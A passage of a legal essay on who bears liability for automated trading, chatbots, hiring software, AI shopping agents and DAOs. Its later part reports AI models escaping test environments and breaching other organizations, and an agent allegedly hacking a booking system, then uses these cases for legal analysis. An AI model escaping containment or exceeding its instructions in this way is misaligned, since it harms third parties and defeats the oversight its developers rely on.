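The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, would have let Quoine cancel the trades. In his view, any reasonable trader who learned of them in that night's market conditions could only have concluded that there had been a fundamental error, as Boonen did the next morning. Mance called computers "outworkers, not overlords" and saw no reason why people who delegated their trading to them should lose the law's protection against obvious mistakes. He thought Quoine's carelessness made no difference, since the same question would arise if a mouse had eaten through the cable to the Quoter Program.

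Mance accepted that the trades were not automatically void and proposed to make them voidable, meaning that a court could undo them but could refuse to do so to protect an innocent third party. He needed this qualification because B2C2's software had already sold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. Nobody had argued that these sales should prevent the reversal, so he did not have to decide how much they mattered.

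The majority thought it "wholly artificial" to ask what people would have agreed to in a conversation they never had. The traders had chosen a system in which nobody would see a contract before it took effect, and they had not bargained for a right to review it later. This position makes good commercial sense, because a firm that buys bitcoin and resells it seconds later needs to know that the purchase will stand. Mance replied that people could also use contract terms to guard against fraud or undue pressure, yet the law protects those who have not done so.

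His approach seems fairer here, because B2C2 recognized the error within hours and most of the bitcoin could still be returned. It would help less in a market where programs had resold everything before anyone noticed the error.

### A program that learns

Neither opinion concerned a program that changes its own behavior. The trial judge had expressly left open how the law would treat a computer that "could therefore be said to have a mind of its own". Suppose instead that B2C2's program adjusts its prices by trial and error. After some months, it raises its price a hundredfold whenever a rival's offers disappear, because it has often found forced buyers at those moments who accept any price. No human chose this strategy, and nobody at B2C2 knows about it.

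Under the majority's approach, B2C2 would probably keep the money. The programmer did not choose the price and so had no reason to think that only mistaken buyers would accept it. Quoine would have to show that someone at B2C2 had discovered the strategy before the trades and let it continue, or should have discovered it and then acted unconscionably. Singapore law treats deliberately shutting one's eyes to the obvious as actual knowledge, so a firm that refused to look at its trading records would risk being treated as if it knew what they showed. A firm that studied the records but honestly failed to understand them would be safer, so the rule could reward traders for using programs they cannot explain.

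Mance's test is easier to apply here because it does not depend on how the program arrived at its price. A reasonable trader would recognize a price of 250 times the market rate as an error whether Boonen had typed it in or a model had learned to charge it. But the test works only for glaring errors. If the program learned to overcharge forced buyers by 15 percent on each of 1,000 trades, no single trade would look like a mistake, and the buyers would probably have no remedy under either approach.

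Another problem is that the majority's definition of "deterministic" could cover a trained model. Once its settings no longer change, such a model can give the same output for the same input every time, even though its programmer neither chose nor foresaw its answers. The programmer's state of mind would then reveal little about why the model offered a particular price. A later court could avoid this problem by relying on the majority's separate explanation that B2C2's program could not develop its own responses to varying conditions.

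### Proving intent: the Coscia case

For some offenses, the prosecution must prove intent, not just missing controls. One is spoofing, which means placing an order while intending to cancel it before anyone can accept it. Suppose a trader wants to buy 10 contracts cheaply. The trader places a small order to buy and then several large orders to sell, which make it look as if the price is about to fall. Other traders lower their prices, the small order goes through, and the trader cancels the large ones. Honest traders often cancel orders too, so the offense depends on what the trader intended when placing the orders.

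Michael Coscia, who traded using algorithms, was the first person a jury convicted under the anti-spoofing provision of the US Commodity Exchange Act. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2017) reported that a federal appeals court unanimously upheld his conviction in August 2017, giving the first appellate guidance on the provision. Coscia had argued that his orders were real, that many traders had dealt at his prices, and that cancellations were common.

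According to Law360 (2017), the algorithms' designer, Jeremiah Park, testified for the prosecution that Coscia had asked for a program that would "act like a decoy". At the appeal hearing, one of the judges pointed to this testimony as critical to showing Coscia's intention. According to the law firm Schulte Roth & Zabel, the programs canceled the large orders after a set time, usually some milliseconds, or once another trader had accepted part of a large order, or once the small orders had gone through. The court thought these settings also strongly suggested fraudulent intent. An honest trader would have little reason to cancel a large sale just because someone had begun to accept it.

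Park wrote the code, but Coscia had the guilty intention. In B2C2 v Quoine, Boonen was both the programmer and a director of B2C2, so the judges did not have to separate these roles. Coscia's conviction suggests that when different people hold the roles, the programmer may matter mainly as a witness to what the client wanted.

A learning program could leave the prosecution without such a witness. If its operator told it only to make money, it might discover on its own that large orders followed by quick cancellations move the price. Nobody would have asked for a decoy or written a cancellation rule. The trading records would still show the pattern, but Schulte Roth & Zabel caution that the Coscia decision may not support a conviction on statistical evidence alone. Prosecutors would probably look for proof that the operator had noticed the pattern and kept the program running. For the companies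 it would create, Delaware's draft bill of June 2026 instead presumes that an AI agent intends its acts.

### An investor sues over an AI-run account

B2C2 and the Quoine customers it traded with were strangers who met through an exchange. An investor who hires a manager to run an AI system has more grounds for a claim, because the manager has made promises about the system. *Tyndaris v VWM*, an English High Court dispute, concerned such promises. Simmons & Simmons' *AI-powered investments* (2019), which draws on the parties' written arguments, describes it as the first English case on who is liable when an AI-powered investment system causes substantial losses.

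In 2017 Tyndaris, an investment manager in Monaco, agreed to run an account for VWM using a system called K1. The system was supposed to predict the mood of financial markets by applying machine learning to live news and social media. VWM wanted trading without human intervention to remove emotion and bias. Trading began in December 2017, and the notional amount invested peaked at $2.5 billion. The account lost about $22 million, including $20 million on February 14, 2018, and VWM demanded that trading stop.

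Tyndaris sued for about $3 million in unpaid fees. VWM counterclaimed for its losses, alleging that it had invested in reliance on Tyndaris's misrepresentations about what K1 could do. The parties disagreed about how K1 worked, how Tyndaris had tested it before marketing it and whether Tyndaris had the expertise to operate it as advertised. They also disputed whether Tyndaris had acted as a prudent professional manager and how much human intervention was appropriate. VWM had asked for no human intervention, which made its position on that point awkward.

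All of these issues concern what people at Tyndaris said and did, so the court could have decided them without asking whether K1 was at fault. Simmons & Simmons note that a manager ordinarily owes its client reasonable care and skill, and that clients could hold it to account even for a system licensed from someone else. A manager might argue that the AI's independent decision broke the chain of causation between the manager's conduct and the loss, but the firm thought this unlikely to persuade a court in the short term. The trial was due in mid-2020, but no judgment on these questions appears to have followed, so the case is mainly evidence of how lawyers frame such a claim.

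### Two Sigma and known defects

In January 2025, the SEC charged two related New York investment advisers, together known as Two Sigma, with failing to reasonably address known vulnerabilities in their investment models (SEC, 2025). Employees had identified the vulnerabilities by March 2019. The SEC treated the failure as a breach of fiduciary duty, an adviser's obligation to act in its clients' interests, and also brought charges over compliance and supervision. Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in penalties, which also settled a separate charge under the whistleblower protection rule. It had voluntarily repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts during the investigation.

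More than eleven years after the Knight order, the SEC again judged a firm, Two Sigma, by how its people had managed its software, and again did not need to ask what a model had intended. The grounds were different because Knight had broken a specific rule about controls, and its staff did not know the old code was still active. Two Sigma's employees knew about the weaknesses, and the firm owed a duty to the clients whose money was at risk. Its position was closer to that of the lender whose board ignored two warnings about its pricing model.

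This difference would matter for a company that left its trading to an AI agent and employed nobody. A regulator would find it hard to prove a claim like the one against Two Sigma, because no employee would have noticed the defect. It could more easily prove a claim like the one against Knight, since it would only have to show that the controls were missing. But the Market Access Rule binds brokers, so in the American stock market the duty to stop a runaway program would fall on the broker that gave the company access.

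## The Air Canada chatbot and companies' liability for their AI

No equivalent of the Market Access Rule specifies which controls an airline or a shop must put on the software that answers its customers. Customers misled by that software have to rely on ordinary contract and tort law. The best-known such case was about the price of two plane tickets.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, cheaper tickets for people traveling because of a death in the family. The chatbot answered that a passenger who had already traveled could claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, that Air Canada did not grant the fare after the trip. Moffatt bought a ticket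 to Toronto for 794.98 Canadian dollars, then a return ticket for $845.38, and applied for a partial refund. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund.

Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Rivers (2024) decided it in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. By his account, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, and did not explain why. Rivers interpreted this as a suggestion that the chatbot was, in his words, "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". He rejected it because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything there, whether it came from a fixed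 page or a chatbot.

The rest of the case was an ordinary claim of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement carelessly, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this caused a loss. Rivers found that Moffatt had proved all five. The airline argued that the correct rule was one click away, but it could not explain why a customer should trust one part of its website more than another.

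He awarded $650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02. (The two ticket prices add up to $10 more than the total Rivers used, so the award seems to be $10 too low.)

Lawyers cite the decision far more often than its rank justifies, though Business Law Today notes that it is not a court decision and no court has to follow it. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list of legal scholars, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and Rivers decided the case on written submissions. Air Canada relied on its contract terms without producing them, so Rivers never had to consider whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have protected it. The airline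 also offered no evidence about how the chatbot worked. Rivers found that it had not taken reasonable care, but other companies cannot tell from the decision how much testing would have been enough.

The Air Canada ruling's central point, that a company cannot disown a false statement it publishes to customers just because software wrote it, is still hard to dispute. Cases are more difficult when another company supplied the software, or when the software takes actions as well as producing statements.

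### Mobley v. Workday: the supplier as agent

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who suffers from anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with software from Workday. All of them turned him down. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

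The main federal laws against job discrimination apply to employers. Workday was not going to employ Mobley, but these laws define "employer" to include "any agent of" an employer. In July 2024, the US District Court for the Northern District of California held in *Mobley v. Workday* that a supplier can be such an agent if employers have delegated to it a function they traditionally perform, such as rejecting applicants. Judge Rita Lin saw no reason to treat a supplier differently for using a program instead of people to read résumés.

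Lin tested the theory with a hypothetical in which a supplier knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers who buy it do not know this. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know what was happening to be liable for intentional discrimination, so nobody would be liable for it unless the supplier was liable as an agent. Lin concluded that the word "agent" closes this gap and that there was no need to wait for Congress.

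The theory does not cover every supplier. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026), which defends Lin's reasoning, notes that she distinguished Workday from the maker of a spreadsheet program that an employer uses to filter out applicants over forty. The spreadsheet carries out the employer's own rule. For Chang, whether a supplier is an agent depends on how much of the decision its product makes. If recruiters almost never override a recommendation, he would treat it like an automatic rejection. If they use it as one consideration among several, he would not treat the supplier as an agent.

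Agency law requires an agent to act under the principal's control, but an employer cannot inspect Workday's proprietary model. Chang replies that a right of control is enough, even if the principal never uses it. Employers can switch features off, audit the results, overrule a rejection or end the contract. This is less convincing than the rest of his argument, because customers can end their contracts with almost any supplier. If so little control is enough, whether a supplier is an agent depends almost entirely on whether the employer delegated the decision to it.

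The case is still far from a verdict, and no court has yet found that Workday's software discriminates. Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination in 2024 but let Mobley proceed with claims of disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group regardless of intent. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to go forward as a nationwide collective action. Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. On June 22, 2026, she also let the claims under California's employment law proceed, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. If the plaintiffs prove those claims, Workday will be liable for its own conduct, whether or not any employer is also liable. In July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling on the age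 claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Chang expects the case to reach summary judgment within the next few years, when a judge would decide whether the evidence justifies a trial.

### Amazon v. Perplexity: the agent as the user's tool

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet, whose Assistant can shop for the user. If the user tells it to find a coffee grinder on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate the site. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use the store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to attach a label that would have let Amazon recognize and block the Assistant.

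Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute. The federal act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization. In March 2026, a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon's store while the case continued. On August 4, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, set that order aside.

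Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out the court's reasoning. Only the browser on the user's own computer communicated with Amazon's servers; Perplexity's servers never did. The user accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help, so Perplexity did not gain access through the Assistant. The Assistant could not be the intruder either, because however advanced, "it is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (opinion quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). The judges were also reluctant to interpret a criminal statute so broadly, because Amazon's reading could have exposed ordinary shoppers to prosecution for using an AI browser.

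The judges decided only who "accesses" a website under these two statutes. They wrote that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the Assistant does. Amazon can still restrict access through its terms of service. Ropes & Gray point out that the result might change if an agent contacted a website directly from its developer's servers, or if it acted with less direction from its user. Amazon has since petitioned the court to reconsider. According to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, Amazon argues that the ruling weakens website owners' power to set terms for AI agents.

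If an AI agent is a tool, someone is still responsible for its acts, and a court must decide whose tool it is. In a comment published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what the ruling means for Perplexity's users, whom Amazon might now pursue instead. Whose tool the agent is also depends on the legal claim. Lin asked which company was performing an employer's function, and the Ninth Circuit asked who had entered a computer. Chang's criterion fits both outcomes, because the employers had handed the decision to Workday, while Comet's users were still choosing what to buy. The criterion would be harder to apply to a user who told the Assistant to keep the kitchen stocked and never looked at the orders.

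### The defense that California removed

Air Canada may have meant that its chatbot was responsible for itself. In California, Assembly Bill 316, described earlier, has barred both developers and users of AI from making that argument since January 1, 2026.

The statute creates no new right to compensation. Suppose a landlord lets an AI agent manage a building's heating. The agent turns the boiler off during a cold week to save money, and a tenant's pipes burst. The landlord cannot argue in defense that the agent made the decision. But a tenant who sues for negligence must still prove that the landlord was at fault, perhaps for giving the agent control of the boiler without setting a minimum temperature, that the cold burst the pipes, and that this kind of harm was foreseeable. The landlord can still argue that the pipes were already cracked, or that the agent's developer should bear part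 of the blame.

A landlord who is not allowed to argue that the agent acted on its own can still argue, with much the same evidence, that nobody could have foreseen what it did. Tenants can respond, as *Law at the Speed of AI* argues, that courts ask whether a defendant could foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it came about, and that published accounts of agents exceeding their instructions have made that kind of harm foreseeable. On this view, the agent's unpredictability is one of the risks the landlord accepted. The argument will get stronger as incidents accumulate, and it helps least in the first case of a new type.

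### Software as a product in the European Union

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It defines software as a product, including AI systems and programs that customers use over the internet. It exempts free and open-source software unless someone supplies it as part of a business. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

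A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after release. A manufacturer can also be liable for defects that appear later if it still controls the software, for instance through updates. Proof also becomes easier. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

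Under the directive, only individuals can claim, not companies. They can claim for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that they did not use for work. Purely financial loss or discrimination is not enough by itself, so neither Moffatt, who overpaid for two tickets, nor Mobley, who was refused jobs, would receive compensation under the directive.

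The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's carelessness had caused an AI system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. People with such claims must therefore rely on member states' own laws.

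### Negligence or strict liability

The EU holds makers of defective products strictly liable, while most American claims over AI still depend on negligence. A defendant in a negligence case pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, but strict liability in its fullest form makes it pay for the harm it causes however careful it was.

A user's care consists mostly of choosing a suitable system, limiting what it can do and checking the results. A user who has done this sensibly is not liable in negligence, even if the agent then causes serious harm. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian who asked an AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer from the class. The request itself was not careless, so a negligence claim would depend on whether the user should have expected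 the agent to break in. Under strict liability, he would have to compensate the other customer whether or not he should have expected it.

For a developer, reasonable care covers testing, the decision to release a model, safeguards and monitoring after release. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios he doubts that judges who see AI as beneficial to society would hold its makers strictly liable under current law. Without strict liability, plaintiffs would have to prove negligence while the industry's safety norms are still forming. But Calo thinks negligence law can push companies toward better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

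His prediction fits what American courts usually do. They reserve strict liability for a few activities, such as blasting, that remain very dangerous even when people take care. Courts have traditionally treated an activity's benefit to the community as a reason to refuse strict liability, but they apply it to blasting even though blasting is useful. A court could likewise accept that AI in general is valuable and still apply strict liability to some unusually dangerous use of it.

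The events of July 2026 are a good test of companies' liability for their AI. In *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, Stan (2026) reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of their test environments, reached the open internet and breached other organizations without being told to by a human. One incident involved OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others. According to Axios, more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about that incident.

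If the outside company in such an incident sued the developer for the cost of repairing its systems, the hacking statute would be a poor basis for the claim because it requires intentional access. If a model is only a tool, as the Ninth Circuit held of Perplexity's Assistant, a person must have intended the access, and nobody at the developer did. The EU directive would not help either, because the victim is a company and a model still in testing may not have reached the market.

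The victim's remaining option is a negligence claim. The developer would struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable, because a closed test environment is meant to prevent a model from affecting anything outside it. The victim would still have to show that the containment or monitoring was worse than a reasonable developer's, and the developer holds most of the evidence. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that courts do not always have to look inside the system. When a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from the event itself, and a victim could argue that a court should do the same when a model escapes a closed test. American courts also often deny compensation in negligence for purely financial loss, so the victim might recover little if it lost only staff time and business.

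Under strict liability, the victim would need to prove only that the model caused the damage and how large the damage was. The developer would have to pay even if it had used the best containment available. That seems defensible here, because the developer chose to run the test and only the developer could make it safer or call it off. The victim had no dealings with the developer and no chance to protect itself by contract. Like negligence, strict liability gives developers a reason to run each test carefully, but it also gives them a reason to run fewer dangerous tests.

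A court may soon have to assess OpenAI's precautions. *Law at the Speed of AI* recounts that California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over this and other alleged cyberattacks. The state alleges that the company endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that it made misleading statements about safety. These are mainly accusations of fault, so the case could help define reasonable care in testing a model, but it may not decide whether a developer that took such care should still pay for the harm.

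### Whether the deploying company should pay

In the July incidents, the developers were running their own models. More often, one company develops a model and another deploys it, and there are good reasons to make the deploying company liable to the victim first. It chose to use an agent for the task, takes the profit, and decides what the agent can spend, sign or delete. The victim usually knows the deployer's name, as Moffatt knew Air Canada's, but may be unable to find out whose model it was using. A deployer that has to pay can seek the money from its supplier. Chang observes that suppliers and business customers already divide such risks through indemnities, which are promises by one party to cover the other's losses.

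This works for an airline, but a small deployer may not understand the model or be able to pay. The espresso shop's owner cannot examine a model that even its developer does not fully understand, and cannot negotiate the developer's standard terms. The shop has only $30,000, so making it liable for $400,000 would not compensate most of its customers. It would also give the developer no reason to improve the model.

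A deployer can limit what an agent does without understanding how it works, just as a van owner can keep the van off an icy road without understanding the brakes. The shop's owner could have barred the agent from taking payment before a supplier had confirmed stock. Lack of money is a more serious problem, and no rule about the deployer's duties can solve it. Either someone else must pay or the deployer must carry insurance. Lior thinks the leading AI developers are often best placed to bear the primary responsibility, and that the companies that host and deploy models should bear a share if their choices contributed to the harm. *Law at the Speed of AI* warns that strict liability would discourage companies from using agents at all unless they can manage and insure the risk.

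Holding the developer liable works only if there is a developer the victim can pursue. Anyone can download an open model and run it without further contact with its publisher. Chang would not treat the publisher as the deployer's agent, because the deployer has delegated nothing to it. A victim could still try to prove that the publisher was negligent in releasing the model, but a small company that builds an agent on an open model may well be the only defendant clearly connected to the harm.

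## Token holders sued as partners: bZx, Ooki and Lido

Air Canada, Workday and Perplexity are registered companies, so nobody suing them had to prove that the defendant existed in law or ask whether its shareholders might have to pay. Both questions are open when the defendant is a DAO whose founders registered no legal entity. Federal judges in California have faced these questions in three lawsuits since 2022. Two concern the same trading business, first called bZx and then Ooki, and the third concerns Lido, a much larger organization.

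### How a DAO acts

A governance token is a tradable blockchain asset that gives its holder a vote in a DAO. Suppose a holder wants the DAO to hire a security firm for $200,000. The holder posts a proposal, and token holders vote on it for a few days, normally with one vote per token. If enough of them approve, a smart contract pays the firm from the treasury, the DAO's common fund. No director or officer has to approve the payment. In some DAOs, a few people hold the keys to the treasury and carry out the votes by hand.

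*Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), a decision of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how Lido makes money. The Ethereum blockchain relies on validators, people who run programs to confirm transactions and receive rewards in its currency, ether. A validator must put up at least 32 ether, worth more than $99,000 in November 2024, and can lose it by confirming transactions dishonestly or incorrectly. Lido pools ether from users who have less money or technical skill. Its token holders vote on which validators get to use the pool. Users receive 90 percent of the rewards, and the validators and Lido take 5 percent each. According to the complaint, Lido had pooled more than $30 billion of ether, which would bring it about $50 million a year.

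Holders vote in proportion to their tokens, so a few large holders can control a DAO. Lido's founders created a billion tokens in 2020, put 36 percent in the treasury and divided the rest among themselves and early investors. In July 2022 the investment firm Dragonfly used its tokens to vote for a sale of more tokens to Dragonfly. Andrew Samuels, who later sued, bought about 132 tokens, which gave him roughly one of every 7.6 million votes.

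A DAO is therefore only partly autonomous. Software carries out its decisions, but people propose and vote on them. These people control the DAO in practice, but if they have not registered a company, no statute determines which of them has legal authority.

### Partners by default

Under California's Corporations Code, two or more people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a general partnership, "whether or not the persons intend to form a partnership". They don't need to register or sign a written agreement. Unless they have agreed otherwise, the partners are jointly and severally liable, so a creditor can collect the partnership's entire debt from any one of them.

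If two friends had run the espresso shop without registering a company, the buyers could have taken the $30,000 in its account and then demanded the remaining $370,000 from whichever friend was richer. The friends would probably have been liable even though an AI agent had made all the decisions, because they owned the business and had set it up to make money for themselves.

The rule is hard on people who never thought of themselves as partners, but it protects outsiders, who cannot see the owners' private arrangements. Owners who want limited liability can get it by registering, and anyone who deals with them can then learn of it from the public record.

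### The theft from bZx

From 2019 bZeroX LLC, founded by Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, ran the bZx Protocol, a set of smart contracts that let users lend cryptocurrency or bet on its price with borrowed money. The company held administrator keys that let it change the code, suspend trading and move the funds in the smart contracts. In August 2021 it transferred control to the bZx DAO, governed by the holders of BZRX tokens, and dissolved. Proskauer's *DAO Deemed General Partnership in Negligence Suit over Crypto Hack* puts the protocol's assets at $80 million at the time.

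Less than three months later, a hacker obtained private keys by sending a phishing e-mail to one of the protocol's developers. The hacker then took all the cryptocurrency the protocol held on two blockchains, worth about $55 million. The DAO approved a plan to compensate users partly in "debt tokens". Nineteen users, who had lost about $1.7 million between them, were dissatisfied with the plan and sued in May 2022.

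The plaintiffs sued for negligence, saying that the protocol's operators should have kept the deposits secure and supervised the developers, and that the developer should have protected the passwords. Unusually, they sued token holders, arguing that the DAO was a general partnership and its token holders were the partners, so each defendant was liable for the entire loss.

In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), Judge Larry Burns of the US District Court for the Southern District of California let the claim go ahead. He looked for a right to take part in management, shared profits and losses, and contributions to the business. BZRX holders could make proposals, vote on them and spend the treasury. They could also vote to divide the treasury among themselves, which looked like a share of the profits. The defendants objected that making token holders liable for everything the DAO did wrong would be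 a "radical expansion" of the law. Burns was not persuaded, noting that the founders had chosen not to register the DAO as an LLC or any other entity with limited liability.

Burns then considered whether each defendant had held tokens. The complaint alleged that Kistner and two investors had, so they stayed in the case. The claims against bZeroX and the operator of a related trading platform failed because neither company held any. Bean had also held tokens, but Burns dismissed him because the court had no jurisdiction over him. The rulings left the two investors in a worse position than bZeroX, which had built the protocol.

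The ruling could affect many people who did much less than these defendants. Frankel (2023), in *Crypto collective token holders must face users' claims under California law*, concluded that anyone eligible to vote in the DAO in 2021 faced liability. A commentator quoted in The Defiant's *Governance Tokens Might Come With Legal Liability, US Judge Says* called this "super, super troubling", because a person can receive governance tokens without consenting or even knowing. Joining a partnership has traditionally required more than receiving a token.

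The defendants pointed out that the nineteen users suing them might also have held BZRX tokens, which would make them partners, and therefore liable, under their own theory. Burns left this question for later. He was deciding only whether the complaint described a valid claim, and at that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true. He did not find that any particular holder was a partner or that anyone had been careless.

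### Suing an organization with no address

By the end of 2021 the bZx DAO had become the Ooki DAO. In September 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, sued it for running an unregistered trading platform. The agency had already settled with bZeroX and its two founders, but the platform was still operating.

A plaintiff normally delivers the lawsuit papers to the defendant or its representative, but the Ooki DAO had no office and no officers. According to Winston & Strawn's *DAOs Watch Out* (2024), the CFTC delivered them through the DAO's online forum and the help chat box on its website. Four outside groups, including the investment firms Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), filed briefs about whether this delivery was valid and what a DAO is in law. Judge William Orrick accepted the delivery in December 2022. He wrote that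 if the DAO did not appear in court, it would be "because of its strategic decision, not because it was unaware of the lawsuit."

The Ooki DAO did not appear, and in June 2023 Orrick entered a default judgment against it in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023), again in the Northern District of California. The Commodity Exchange Act applies to any "person", which it defines to include associations. Orrick found that, under both California and federal law, the Ooki DAO was an unincorporated association, roughly a group of people acting together for a common purpose without a registered entity. The CFTC could therefore sue it as a person.

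The outside groups argued that token holders voted on governance and had nothing to do with users' individual trades. Orrick answered that the holders controlled the administrator keys and, by voting, could change the code, suspend trading and direct where funds went. He found three violations: offering leveraged trades outside a registered exchange, acting as a futures broker without registration, and failing to carry out identity and anti-money-laundering checks. The law allowed a penalty of $214,514 for each violation, or $643,542 in total.

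The judgment also banned the DAO from trading in the markets the CFTC regulates and from registering with the agency, and ordered it to take down its website. The DAO had ignored the lawsuit and might ignore the order too, so the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also told any American web host or domain registrar that received notice of the order to take the site down. Orrick thought removing the site might be the only way to give the ban any effect. But a web host cannot delete a smart contract from the Ethereum blockchain, so a user with enough technical skill could still reach the code directly.

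The judgment carries less legal authority than its penalty and shutdown order suggest. Because the DAO did not defend itself, Orrick took the CFTC's factual allegations as true. The outside groups did contest the legal definition of an association, so he heard some opposing argument on that question. But the judgment is against the DAO and does not order any individual token holder to pay.

### Mersinger's dissent

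The CFTC defined the association's members as the holders who had voted their tokens. Commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented when the agency brought the case. She saw no basis for this definition in the Commodity Exchange Act or in earlier decisions, and objected to the agency making new policy through a lawsuit without first consulting the public.

She also thought the definition unfair and likely to discourage good governance. Two people might each hold 1,000 tokens. One votes once, on a proposal to change the DAO's name, and the other never votes. Only the voter becomes a member of the association and risks personal liability for its violations, although neither had anything to do with the illegal trades. Even a vote to make the platform comply with the law would create that risk. Mersinger would have pursued the founders for aiding and abetting, which the statute expressly covers.

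Her criticism is persuasive as applied to small holders. A vote is some evidence that a person helps run a business, but a vote on one minor proposal is very weak evidence. Her alternative works less well after the founders have left, because the remaining holders may keep an illegal platform going with no particular person to accuse of assisting it.

### The argument that Lido is only software

Samuels bought his Lido tokens on a cryptocurrency exchange in April and May 2023 and sold them at a loss in June. He sued that December on behalf of everyone who had acquired the tokens in the previous year or since. He argued that they were securities, that Lido had never registered them as federal law requires, and that buyers could therefore recover their losses.

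One of Lido's three founders lived in Cyprus, another lived in the Cocos (Keeling) Islands, an Australian territory in the Indian Ocean, and nobody seemed to know where the third was. Samuels therefore also sued four investment firms: Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz, Dragonfly and Robot Ventures. The *Amended Complaint* (2024) from his lawyers, Gerstein Harrow, named Lido itself as "a general partnership". If the firms were partners in it, they would be liable for its debts.

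Lido did not respond to the lawsuit. A company called Dolphin CL then came forward to argue on its behalf, which Fenwick's *The Legal Landscape for DAOs* explains as an attempt to prevent a default judgment like the one against Ooki. According to Gizmodo's *Judge Rules Decentralized Autonomous Organizations Aren't So Decentralized*, which cites Bloomberg, Lido's investors had prompted Dolphin's creation for this purpose.

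Dolphin argued that there was nothing to sue. It said Lido was a set of programs stored at public addresses on the Ethereum blockchain, that no person or group owned or operated them, and that anyone could copy the code and start another Lido. It also said the DAO was just another system of smart contracts, so it could not have launched the software or hired anyone.

Judge Vince Chhabria rejected this argument in November 2024, writing that the complaint described "the actions of an entity run by people", not those of an autonomous program. Lido's token holders voted on decisions, and Lido kept its income in a treasury and had hired more than 70 employees. Dolphin replied that the votes were merely "polls" and that Lido could not have employees because it was not a legal entity. Chhabria found the second reply circular, since whether Lido was a legal entity was the question in dispute. He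 added that it did not matter whether anyone could copy the code, because Samuels was suing the people who operated this version.

Lido's opponents still had to prove these allegations. The judge's reasons show how much the argument depends on the facts. An organization with no votes, staff or treasury would be harder to describe as run by people.

Chhabria then found that the complaint described a general partnership. The founders had set up a service that kept part of the rewards, and they allegedly planned to distribute this money to themselves and other holders. The defendants argued that partnership law does not fit a DAO. A new partner normally needs the consent of all the others, and a partnership must normally buy out a partner who leaves. Anyone, however, can buy or sell Lido's tokens on an exchange. Chhabria replied that partners can change both rules by agreement, even an unspoken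 one. He found it reasonable to infer that Lido's founders had agreed to change them, because they had designed Lido to let people join and leave by trading tokens.

He applied California law partly because nobody asked him to apply any other. For a registered company, the internal affairs doctrine would have called for the law of the state where it was formed, but Lido had no such state. By not registering, the founders gave up the chance to choose which law would govern their organization.

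### Why Robot Ventures got out

Samuels argued that the partners were only those holders with enough tokens to take a meaningful part in running the business. Chhabria examined the complaint against each of the four firms.

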